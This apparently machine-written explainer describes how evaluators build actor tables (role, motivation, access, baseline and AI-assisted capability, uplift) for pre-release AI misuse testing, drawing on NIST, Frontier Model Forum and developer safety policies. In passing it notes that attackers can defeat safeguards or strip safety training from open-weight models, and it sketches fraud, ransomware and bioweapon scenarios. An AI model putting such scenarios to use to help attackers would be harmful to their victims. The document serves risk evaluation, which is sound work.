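# How to build actor tables for AI misuse evaluations

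## What an actor table records

An actor table is a planning document for people who test whether an AI system could help someone cause harm. Each row describes one person or group who might misuse the system. The columns record who they are, what they want, how they get access to the system, what they can do without it and what they could do with it. The last two columns record how much difference the system makes to what they can do, and which test would measure that difference.

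Developers of general-purpose AI models run misuse evaluations before release, but a result alone describes only the model. Suppose a model writes a convincing fraudulent email. Criminals who already employ a good writer gain little from it. Someone who writes badly may gain a lot, or may gain nothing because they have no way to collect the money. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, says that misuse risk depends on the model, society's defences, and the motives, resources and constraints of malicious people. An actor table records the assumptions about those people so that others can check them.

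Actor tables have no standard name or layout. NIST uses the term "threat profile" for a record of the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) builds a profile from six resource attributes, including money and time. The table in *AI Integrity* (2026), a work on hidden backdoors in AI models, has columns for motivation, technical capability, resource constraints, access and the consequences if caught. It lacks columns for capability without and with AI, which matter most when the concern is misuse but are hardly needed in a work about attacks on AI systems themselves.

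### The terms

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives cyber offence and the development of biological weapons as examples. NIST's draft also covers harms that already happen, such as generating intimate images of real people without their consent, but excludes accidents. The threat actor is the person or group who might do the harm. The table has no row for an AI system that turns against its own operators, because that is a different problem.

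Most serious harms take several steps, and the sequence an actor must complete is called the pathway. In email fraud, the pathway is roughly to choose a victim, write to them, keep up the exchange and receive the money. NIST points out that a model may help with only some steps in a pathway, while others depend on physical infrastructure or on ways of distributing the harmful product. The step that most limits the actor is called the bottleneck.

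The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines a capability evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Test scores become evidence about risk only after analysts connect them to a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about.

Baseline capability is what the actor can do without the AI system under assessment. The actor still has other tools, so an actor table has to name its comparator: no AI, internet search, or the AI models already available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sets its baseline in a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to matter. NIST's draft compares a new model with what attackers already have, including existing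 AI models. The choice affects the result because a new model will usually look more dangerous when compared with no AI than when compared with last year's models.

Uplift is the difference between AI-assisted and baseline capability, as a ratio or as a plain difference. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. People often run the two together, but a model can give someone a great deal of uplift and add very little risk. The reason shows up in the four factors from which Murray and colleagues build their estimates. In simplified form:

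expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

A model may increase expected harm much more by slightly improving the success rate of a large, active population than by greatly improving that of an actor who hardly ever tries. An actor table provides information for estimating the last three factors. The number of such actors is a separate estimate, which NIST recommends making.

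### Column by column

The role cell should be narrow enough that two readers would picture the same person. It should specify whether the person acts alone or in a group, and whether they are new to the activity or practised in it. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from the US research organisation RAND, with levels ranging from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each role needs its own row because different actors can use the same capability for different purposes. NIST gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently.

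Murray and colleagues built nine cyber risk models. In seven of them, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline, but it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. This evidence is tentative because human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, while language models playing experts supplied estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. But if the finding is even roughly right, no single "typical attacker" can represent the rest.

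The motivation entry records what the actor counts as success and how long they will keep trying. Murray and colleagues leave out a separate entry for intent because, they argue, it follows from the actor and the type of attack. That works well enough for organised crime, where money explains nearly everything. It works less well for two people with the same skills but different aims, because someone with a grievance may continue after the returns stop, when someone who wants quick money would quit.

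Access covers the actor's route to the model, whether safeguards operate on that route, and what other resources the actor has, such as equipment and money. The route could be a consumer chat product, a programming interface, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Murray and colleagues assume complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because attackers have defeated the safeguards or because they have modified an open-weight model. This cautious assumption leaves safeguards out of the calculation, so a developer who wants to know how much protection a safeguard gives needs an entry that assumes more limited access.

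A useful entry for capability without AI records, for each step of the pathway, whether the actor completes or fails it and with what tools, rather than giving a rating such as "low".

The "capability with AI" entry describes what the same actor could do with the same time and budget if the only change were access to AI. It starts as a forecast. NIST recommends drawing up threat profiles before training begins, when there is no model to test, and forecasting from similar models already in use. An evaluation can later replace the forecast with a measurement, but only for the steps it covered.

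The difference column records the kind and size of the change the AI system brings. Murray and colleagues separate three kinds: efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks), and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims).

The choice of test depends on what kind of difference the model is expected to make and at which step. If experts believe that one missing skill holds the actor back, the evaluator can check whether the model supplies that skill. The Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If nobody is sure where the obstacle is, a threat simulation is more suitable. People attempt a large part of the scenario in a safe imitation, with and without the model, and the evaluator compares how often they succeed.

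### Two actors in email fraud

The table below is an invented illustration. In both rows the comparator is internet search and ordinary office software.

| Role | Motivation | Access | Capability without AI | Capability with AI | Difference | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner working alone, with no contacts in fraud | Quick money; gives up after a few failures | Consumer account on a chat assistant, safeguards on | Sends clumsy messages; loses the thread when a victim replies; cannot collect money safely | Sends fluent messages and answers replies plausibly; still cannot collect money safely | Better exchanges, but few more completed frauds | Whether beginners with the assistant sustain a believable exchange more often than beginners with search, and whether it removes the payment obstacle |
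| Organised crew with separate people for research, writing and payments | Steady income; treats failures as a cost of business | Paid accounts on several services; an open-weight model on rented machines | Runs convincing frauds; staff time limits how many at once | Runs frauds of about the same quality, many more at once and in more languages | More frauds, each about as likely to succeed as before | How many exchanges one person can supervise with the model at the quality the crew already reaches |

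A reader can use the role cells to decide whom to recruit for a test. Beginners can play the beginner, but they would play the crew poorly because the crew's members know what a convincing exchange looks like. The motivation cells help determine how long the test should last. A participant playing the beginner should get only a few attempts, because the beginner would give up long before the fiftieth try.

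The access cells determine which version of the model to test. For the beginner, it is the product as sold, including its refusals. For the crew, testing the product's refusals would not show what they could do, because a group that runs an open-weight model can remove its safety training without anyone outside noticing.

The two baseline cells show why a test of email quality, the obvious thing to measure, would mislead on both rows. It would exaggerate the danger from the beginner, who writes better emails with AI but still cannot collect payment. It would also miss the crew's main gain, which is in volume, because their emails were already good. The capability cells with AI also record what stays the same, such as the beginner's payment problem, so that an evaluator does not mistake progress on one step for progress on the whole fraud.

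Someone who knows this kind of crime might object that beginners can pay others to collect the money. If so, collecting it is not a bottleneck, and the beginner's row needs rewriting, starting with the baseline. The objection is useful because it applies to a specific cell. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their uncertain estimates on similar grounds, because specific figures let experts find where they disagree.

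### From past attacks to future actors

Security analysts already had structured ways of describing attacks. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and defenders try to break the sequence. The Diamond Model relates four features of each intrusion: adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. The MITRE ATT&CK knowledge base sorts attackers' behaviour in real incidents under fourteen tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving stolen data out.

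Zhang objects that these frameworks work backwards from the traces left by a break-in. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such traces, because the people who might misuse it have not yet acted. Everything the developer believes about their skill, money and patience is an assumption, whether or not anyone writes it down. For example, an evaluation that gives biology students one afternoon with a model assumes an actor with a student's training and one afternoon to spend.

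Zhang therefore wants evaluators to specify the actor first, and compares this to the pre-analysis plans that commit researchers in medicine and economics to a method before they see the data. If the row is fixed in advance, evaluators will find it harder to decide afterwards that a worrying result involved an unrealistic attacker, or that a reassuring one applied to every attacker.

Forward-looking work still uses the older frameworks. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues select the ATT&CK tactics at which failure would stop the attack, then estimate how likely the actor is to get through each one, first without AI and then with increasingly capable AI. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), likewise recommends starting from the Kill Chain or ATT&CK and stating assumptions about actors' skills, tools and resources alongside. The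 frameworks list the steps of an attack, and the actor table describes who has to complete them. Because the frameworks are based on past incidents, they will not contain a route that only AI makes possible.

### Who uses the tables

Developers need this information most directly, whatever they call the document that holds it. Every member of the Forum has published a safety framework that commits it to some response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to deployment, when a model reaches a specified capability. A common example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training with weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can test for that ability until someone has decided who those people are and what they could do without the model. The decision matters more for an open-weight release because, as Zhang stresses, the developer cannot undo the release.

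Evaluators inside and outside companies use the same information to choose participants, tools and time limits. NIST recommends that they compare the expertise, resources and time of a red team (the testers who play the attacker) with those of the actor it represents, and compensate for any gap.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST included threat profiles in its voluntary guidelines; NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* opened the second draft for comment until 15 March 2025. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments that determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common risk limits that would allow comparison between companies, outside audits and eventually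 enforcement. For misuse, that comparison depends on which actors each company tested for. If one tested for the beginner and another for the crew, their results measure different risks, even if both reports are headed "fraud".

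## Why labels such as "bad actor" fail

A misuse test measures what particular people achieve with a model in a given time and on a given budget, so the result can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical model completes a harmful task in 3 of every 100 attempts. An attacker who makes 5 independent attempts has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who makes 100 has about a 95% chance. Evaluators call these scores pass@5 and pass@100, and Zhang asks which better reflects the time and money an attacker could sustain. An evaluator who has assumed only "a bad actor" cannot answer, and so could report the same model as a minor concern or as one with which an attacker is almost certain to succeed.

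Skill matters just as much. Zhang describes a March 2026 experiment by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. The result shows little about trained virologists, who might have known many of the answers already, and it doesn't show whether the novices could have acted on what they learned. Summarising it as "AI helps bad actors" hides these limits, because the summary omits that the participants were novices and that the tasks tested knowledge.

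Such labels also make comparisons between tests misleading. Suppose two companies test identical models on the same task (the numbers are again invented). One recruits people with no relevant training, whose success rate rises from 2% to 10% with the model. The other recruits graduates in the subject, whose rate rises from 30% to 36%. If both companies report the result for "low-skilled actors", one model appears to multiply success by five and the other to raise it by a fifth. Because each company is measuring "against a different zero", as Zhang puts it, a reader would wrongly attribute the difference to the models instead of the participants.

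He compares the problem to the ratings investors use to judge companies' environmental and social conduct. Correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what the agencies chose to assess contributed 38% of the divergence. If the analogy holds, a shared way of describing attackers would remove some of the disagreement between evaluations but leave much of it.

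### What twelve developers publish

Zhang surveyed the twelve AI developers that had published safety policies for their most advanced models by 21 April 2026. He extracted every phrase in those policies that described a threat actor in connection with offensive cyber operations or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Eight developers gave some description of an actor for weapons: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Anthropic also gave one for cyber. Zhang found no description of an actor in either area from Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia, and apparently none from xAI. These companies may discuss the harm at length without saying who would cause it.

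Even the count of eight includes questionable entries. Meta's cyber entry refers to the human experts Meta compares a model with, not to an attacker. One of G42's entries is "even a determined actor", which gives a tester almost no information about the attacker.

Magic, which builds AI for programming, gave the fullest description in its July 2024 policy: a malicious person with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1m on computing power and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could begin designing a test from that, though it leaves out whether the person works alone and what other tools they have. For weapons, however, the same policy refers to a "non-expert malicious actor or an expert", which covers every level of expertise.

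These gaps matter because several of the companies also promise realistic tests. Microsoft, for example, wants the resources it uses for elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best) to reflect those available to attackers. Zhang argues that a test can be realistic only relative to a particular attacker, so nobody can check the promise until the company describes one. He adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no attacker descriptions, although they have the least control over a model after release.

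### Four descriptions of a low-skilled actor

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and G42 each describe someone with little skill who might use AI to make a biological weapon. The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Zhang's survey. The table also includes Magic's cyber attacker for contrast.

| Developer and date | Person | Time | Money |
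|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees | No figure | No figure |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A "non-subject matter expert" | No figure | No figure |
| G42, February 2025 | An individual with only introductory biology experience | No figure | No figure |
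| Magic, July 2024 (cyber) | A malicious person at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate | 3 months | $1m of computing power |

A computer science graduate who has never studied biology would fit Amazon's description, as would a retired lawyer or a civil engineer. She fits Anthropic's because she has a technical degree. Whether she fits OpenAI's depends on whether a computing degree is "relevant" to biology. She doesn't fit G42's, which assumes some introductory biology. Microsoft would class her as medium-skilled, since its example of a medium-skilled actor is someone with a STEM (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) education. The five companies could therefore disagree about whether to recruit her for a test of low-skilled misuse, even if each followed its own policy.

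Anthropic's earlier wording described attackers in more detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the version in force in May 2025, which assumed attackers with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise. That version compared what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The current version, effective 8 July 2026, still mentions technical background but omits the funding and the year.

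For stronger attackers, by contrast, Anthropic's policy has become more specific, and it now describes a strong team in more detail than a weak individual. In April 2026 its example was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. On 26 May Anthropic revised the threshold to refer to a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Another footnote sets the best AI models of 2023 as the point of comparison.

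OpenAI's definition of a novice dates from April 2025 and appears to still be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework covering its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The wording of the other ten policies is what Zhang found in April 2026, and the companies may have changed it since.

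### The agreement on non-experts in biology

Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum reported in May 2025 that its six member companies with published thresholds had converged on roughly the same threshold for biology. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". Several companies also had thresholds for experts, but the companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors.

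The agreement does not specify the size of the uplift. Companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge what those words require. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 (invented figures), one company could call the doubling significant while another called the result negligible.

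The baseline also varied, which affects the measured uplift. OpenAI compared its models with tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with online resources from 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. Companies differed, too, on how dependable the help must be. Amazon's threshold required that the non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and one of Meta's required consistent execution of laboratory procedures. OpenAI's wording had no such condition, so a single lucky success might count against a model there but not at Amazon.

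Even the label "non-expert" obscures a disagreement about whether to define actors by their expertise or their resources. Google DeepMind's threshold in May 2025 referred to a "low-resourced actor", and its September 2025 policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Both phrases describe resources rather than expertise, so a virologist with no money fits the earlier one even though she is an expert.

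The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, because information alone may not get someone a laboratory or dangerous materials. A loose description does limited harm there, since it only prompts a closer look. But whoever carries out the assessment needs to know which non-expert it is about.

### Two people under one label

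OpenAI's definition of "novice" fits both a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory and a technician who has followed laboratory routines for ten years but knows little of the theory behind them. The graduate may understand a procedure but fail to carry it out. A written test would miss this main obstacle, so the evaluator should have her attempt a harmless practical task with and without the model. The technician already has practical skills, so the evaluator should test whether the model helps him plan unfamiliar work and diagnose what went wrong.

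Microsoft describes an "expert" as someone with PhD-level education in a related field. This covers both a microbiologist who finished her doctorate last year and a scientist who spent twenty years in a state weapons programme. The recent graduate would be a "sub-expert" according to research by Ouagrham-Gormley, on which Zhang draws, because she knows advanced theory but has no practical experience of weapons development. A test for her should show whether the model can make up for that lack. The veteran does not need such help, so a useful test would measure whether the model saves him time or gives him ideas he would not have had.

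"Well-resourced" could describe a criminal gang with several million dollars from past extortion, or a military cyber unit with trained staff, its own systems and years to work. The gang can rent a lot of computing power but wants a return within weeks, so its test should allow many attempts over a short period. For the military unit, the evaluator would need experienced specialists working over a longer period, to test whether the model improves on work they already do well.

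The range is widest for "terrorist", a label that describes an attacker's motive but not their means. By Zhang's estimate, the person who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most $75. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69m, in 2026 dollars, on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. A test for the lone attacker might examine whether a chat assistant helps someone with a few dollars and an ordinary account plan an attack. A test for the organisation would need trained chemists, and would measure whether the model helps them overcome technical problems that the group could not solve by spending money.

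"Terrorist" belongs in the motivation column of an actor table, and "novice" and "expert" give a rough idea of skill. But "bad actor" adds nothing, because we already assume that everyone in the table might cause harm on purpose.

### The case for broad labels

Companies have reasons to write safety policies broadly. A policy should outlast any one scenario, and Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it replaced a rule that set elicitation at 1% of computing power with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of attackers, because it had found that specific methods can go out of date. Precise figures can also be read too literally. If a policy names an attacker with three months and $1m, a company might feel free to ignore a model that would let the same person succeed in four months.

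Publishing a detailed profile can also be dangerous, because identifying the step that holds one attacker back would show others where to concentrate their efforts. Zhang accepts that keeping evaluations secret may reduce this danger, although it also makes independent checking harder.

An empty entry in Zhang's table does not prove that a company tested without an attacker in mind. His survey covers what companies publish, and they may keep fuller descriptions private. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers and outside experts work out detailed scenarios that specify the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities involved and the other tools required.

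These arguments support a broad policy much better than a vague evaluation report. A company can keep "novice" in its policy for years if it specifies in each report what kind of novice it tested. It can also put figures in the policy as examples, as Anthropic does for its well-resourced team, so that a slightly poorer or slower attacker still counts. It can replace those examples when they become outdated, since policies can be revised often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

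The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold the attack pathway than to withhold a description of the attacker. Magic published an attacker's education, time and budget without explaining how to attack anything. If the remaining details are sensitive, a company can show them to reviewers in confidence. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report for external review, it redacts the reviewers' copy only where the law requires it or to protect its legal rights, and the reviewers comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were justified.

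A company may run a sound test using a good attacker profile it hasn't published, but a regulator comparing two companies cannot tell an unpublished profile from a missing one. Zhang wants companies to describe their attackers in common terms, so that readers of their reports can see when two companies have tested for different people. He does not ask companies to agree on which attackers matter most.

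## Choosing the actors and stating role and motivation

Every row in an actor table leads to a test that costs money to run, so evaluators have to choose the few attackers worth including from the many they can imagine. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and developing them into scenarios. Each scenario specifies the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Evaluators can use much the same procedure for other kinds of harm.

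### From the harm to the attacker

In an invented case, a hospital group loses its computer systems for a week. Evaluators list who could want that to happen and write each candidate's motive beside their name. An extortion gang wants a ransom. A hostile state's cyber unit wants to be able to disrupt a rival during a crisis. A political group objects to something the hospitals do, and a dismissed administrator wants revenge. Evaluators remove any candidate for whom they can't think of a believable motive.

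The Frontier Model Forum suggests finding candidate actors through surveys, expert interviews, and workshops that bring AI researchers together with security specialists. Including both groups helps because security specialists who defend hospitals, for example, know who attacks them, while AI researchers have a better idea of what the next model could help an attacker do. The guidance also tells companies to state which intentions the scenario covers.

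### From past incidents to the attacker

A list drawn up this way is limited to people somebody thought of, and incident records help fill the gaps. The Frontier Model Forum gives two precedents, NotPetya and the Morris Worm. NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread in 2017 from Ukraine to companies around the world. A graduate student released the Morris Worm in 1988 and later said he had not meant to cause damage. Someone who asks only who wants to disable a hospital could easily miss attackers like these, whose software also hit organisations they had nothing against.

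Evaluators can also look for attackers in regular surveys of intrusions, such as the M-Trends report from the security company Mandiant, and in AI developers' reports on misuse of their products. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity.

All such records are biased because they include only people whose activity somebody noticed. They omit people who never tried because they lacked the skill, who may be the people an AI system would help most. Evaluators therefore have good reason to add a row when they find an incident, but little reason to delete one just because they found none. In biology, where deliberate attacks are rare, evaluators must rely much more on experts and on reasoning backward from the harm.

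Suppose that past incidents add three candidates to the hospital group's list, bringing the total to seven: a teenager who breaks into networks to impress friends, a second extortion gang that works from another country, and a current administrator who would misuse his password for money.

### Merging and splitting rows

Two candidate actors belong in one row if evaluators would recruit the same participants for both, give them the same model and time, and score the results the same way. For example, two gangs in different countries belong in one row if they have similar skills and resources, because their location doesn't change the test.

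The dismissed administrator and the current one should have separate rows, although the same participants could play both. The dismissed one has to get into the network first, while the current one already has a working password, so the current one's test starts at a later step. The teenager and the political group also differ, though both have little money and want attention. The teenager will attack anything and loses interest after a weekend, while the group may spend months on one hospital. If evaluators have only one afternoon on one practice network, these two rows lead to the same test. The evaluators should then merge them and record that the result doesn't apply to an effort lasting months.

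That leaves six rows. An appendix should list each merged or deleted candidate with the reason for the change, so that reviewers can challenge specific decisions.

A finished list also needs a check for skilled attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled actors and generally leave out advanced persistent threats, the skilled and well-funded groups that can stay inside a network for a long time. Such groups may gain less from AI at first and may care more about international norms, but they could also do the most harm. The Forum's report reproduces the cyber thresholds of six member companies. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's give the attacker's skill level, and none gives a motive. An evaluator who copied actors from those thresholds would probably not write a row for the state's cyber unit, although Microsoft's highest threshold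 does mention a "well-resourced and expert actor".

The choice of actors also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum recommends revising threat models as new incident reports, threat intelligence and capability assessments arrive. If attackers begin using a model for an unexpected step, evaluators may need to split a row they merged earlier.

### Describing the role with STIX

Security analysts already have a vocabulary for describing attackers in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard maintained by the standards body OASIS. According to *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), organisations use it to share information about cyber threats in a consistent, machine-readable form, so that they can anticipate attacks and respond faster.

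STIX describes what kind of attacker someone is separately from what they do in an attack. Zhang counts twelve actor types, including criminal, hacker and terrorist, and OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), a list of corrections, adds "private-sector". There are seven roles:

- agent, who carries out attacks
- director, who decides what the others do
- independent, who works alone
- infrastructure architect, who designs the systems used in attacks
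- infrastructure operator, who runs those systems
- malware author, who writes the malicious software
- sponsor, who pays

One person can have several of these roles. *6.10 Threat Actor Role*, a page from version 2.0 of the standard, gives the example of someone who both finances and directs attacks.

The roles are useful in an actor table because they show which member of a group would use the AI system. In the extortion gang, the malware author may use it all day while the sponsor may never use it. Evaluators might recruit general security staff if the row contains only "ransomware gang", but they would know to look for programmers if the entry were "crime syndicate; the member who writes the software, supported by two people who run the servers".

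STIX lacks much of what evaluations need, though. Analysts use it mainly to label attackers whose activity they have seen or suspect, and Zhang points out that its labels were not meant as a scale for calibrating tests. None of its vocabularies covers an attacker's access to an AI model or what the attacker could do without one. Its roles, such as malware author and infrastructure operator, also fit only computer attacks, so they don't describe someone who grows bacteria in a laboratory.

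The actor types have a different problem because they mix several kinds of fact. "Nation-state" describes who the attacker works for, "terrorist" describes a motive, and "insider-disgruntled" describes a position and a mood. *6.9 Threat Actor Label*, also from version 2.0, says that one actor can be both a disgruntled insider and a spy. This overlap causes no trouble when analysts share intelligence, since an extra label gives colleagues one more way to find a record. In an actor table, it makes it hard to tell whether two rows describe the same person.

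Evaluators can fill some of these gaps themselves, because STIX lets users add their own terms to its vocabularies. The charter in OASIS's *Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee* also lists actor subtypes and motivation among the subjects on which the committee may extend the standard.

### What motivation decides

STIX has ten terms for motivation: accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge and unpredictable. OASIS explains that motivation affects how intense an attack is and how long it lasts. A vandal who wants notoriety may attack fiercely and then quickly lose interest.

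For an evaluation, motivation decides which target the actor attacks, what they count as success, whether they continue after a failure, and how much they mind being caught. Each of these changes the test, even when skill stays the same. Imagine three people who took the same security course, spent five years in the same kind of job, and now have the same equipment and the same AI model. One wants money, one acts from political conviction, and one follows a government's orders. (The example is invented.)

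| Motive | Target | Success | After a failure | If defenders notice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Any organisation likely to pay | A ransom | Moves to another victim within a day or two | Acceptable once the systems are down, because the victim has to know about the attack in order to pay | Many practice networks, one day on each; count those the participant could disable |
| Ideology | One hospital group whose policy she opposes | Disruption that the public hears about | Returns for months | Acceptable; she may claim responsibility | One practice network modelled on the target; repeated attempts over several weeks |
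| State orders | One hospital group chosen by superiors | Hidden access that the state can use in a crisis | Tries other routes until the orders change | The operation has failed | One well-defended practice network with active defenders; the attempt ends when they notice |

The motive also affects how evaluators should read a result. Suppose they run only the test designed for the extortionist, on 40 practice networks. Without the model, a participant gets far enough to disable 4 networks and goes unnoticed by the defenders in 1. With the model, the participant gets far enough to disable 12 but still goes unnoticed in only 1.

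The model has tripled the number of opportunities for the extortionist, who can act at once and doesn't care which victim pays. It has made no difference for the state's operator, because only the unnoticed intrusion counts. The activist's result depends on whether the single network resembling her target is among the 12. If it isn't, she has failed so far, but a one-day test is weak evidence about someone who would keep trying for months. An evaluator who reported only that the model triples the success of skilled attackers would be right only about the extortionist.

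How much an actor minds being caught also affects the access entry. Someone who fears arrest may avoid a service that checks identities and use an open-weight model instead, even if it is less capable. The activist who plans to claim responsibility has less reason to avoid such a service.

Government orders don't fit neatly into the STIX list. A state employee may work for the salary, while the state wants dominance or gain for its organisations. The row should record the state's motive, because the state chooses the target and decides when to stop.

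### The dispute over including motivation

Zhang leaves motivation out of his taxonomy. He set out to classify the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, and all six of his attributes describe skill, knowledge, organisation or resources. He doesn't argue that motives are irrelevant, and the text accompanying his two sample profiles mentions them. One profile is of an ideologically committed researcher who has pursued a goal for months. The other is of a small criminal group that plans between a day and a week ahead because its members want to make money quickly. The group's time horizon therefore reflects its motive, although the profile has no separate entry for motivation.

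A longer time horizon can represent the activist's persistence, but it cannot distinguish her from the state's operator, who may be just as patient. The two differ in whether they can accept the attack being noticed, and the entries for skill, money and time don't show that difference.

The best argument for leaving motivation out is that nobody can observe it reliably. An older version of STIX from OASIS used the term "presumed intent", even though it covered attackers whose past behaviour analysts could study. Evaluators usually describe people who have not done anything yet. They can specify a hypothetical attacker's budget and design a test around it, but if they guess the motive wrongly, they may set the wrong target and stop the test too early.

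The three intruders above could all break into the same hospital using the same methods, so their intent does not follow from the actor and the attack. Murray and colleagues omitted intent on the grounds that it does, which may be true for the nine cyber scenarios they modelled.

Guru and colleagues show another way to deal with uncertain intent. Their score, Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score, rates accounts and techniques from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. An account or technique with a zero for one component can therefore still score above zero, which is impossible in traditional cyber risk formulas because they multiply threat, vulnerability and impact.

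They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit while experimenting with an AI coding tool. Suppose an analyst scores this case 0 out of 10 for intent, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact (invented scores on a simplified scale). Multiplying the scores gives 0, so nobody reviews the case, whereas adding them gives 17 out of 30, which leads somebody to investigate. The same applies to a person with clear intent who has built working malware but has no known victim.

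Guru and colleagues acknowledge that adding means the score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed. It indicates how much attention a case deserves. A security professional who built the same exploit with permission could also score 17, and an analyst would have to tell the two apart. Multiplication is still correct for estimating expected harm, because an actor who never attempts an attack causes none.

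An actor table helps evaluators decide what to test and supplies figures for estimating harm. Evaluators who don't know an actor's motive should therefore keep the row and write "unknown" instead of "none". They can then calculate the expected harm for a range of attempt counts, including zero.

Stereotyping is a more serious objection than uncertainty because evaluators may not notice they are doing it. Someone who reads "ideology" may picture a follower of a particular religion or a citizen of a particular country. If testers then write all their requests in that imagined person's language and style, they will miss how the model responds to everyone else. A company that built its safeguards around the same picture would also wrongly suspect many ordinary users.

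An actor's motive is best described by what it leads the actor to do. "Returns to one target for months and is willing to be arrested" is more useful to a tester than "extremist", and doesn't suggest any nationality or faith. The actor's language belongs in the row only if it affects the test, for example because a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages.

On balance, the table should include motivation, provided the entry is about behaviour. If two plausible motives lead to the same test, evaluators can list both, as in "money or notoriety". But if the motives call for different tests, leaving them out means choosing one of those tests without saying so. Zhang designed his taxonomy so that users can add attributes, so it can include motivation.

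### Insiders and people who mean no harm

An insider's position gives them access that outsiders lack. STIX treats insiders as types of actor, but an actor table is clearer if the role entry gives the person's job, the access entry lists what the job lets them reach, and the motivation entry gives their reason for acting. Like outsiders, insiders can act out of revenge, greed or conviction.

The test should start from the access the insider already has. A model that excels at breaking into networks offers little to the hospital's current administrator, because he can log in. Evaluators should find out what he still can't do, such as reach systems outside his own department, and test whether the model helps him do it. If they test only attacks from outside, they may judge a model harmless when it would help him a great deal.

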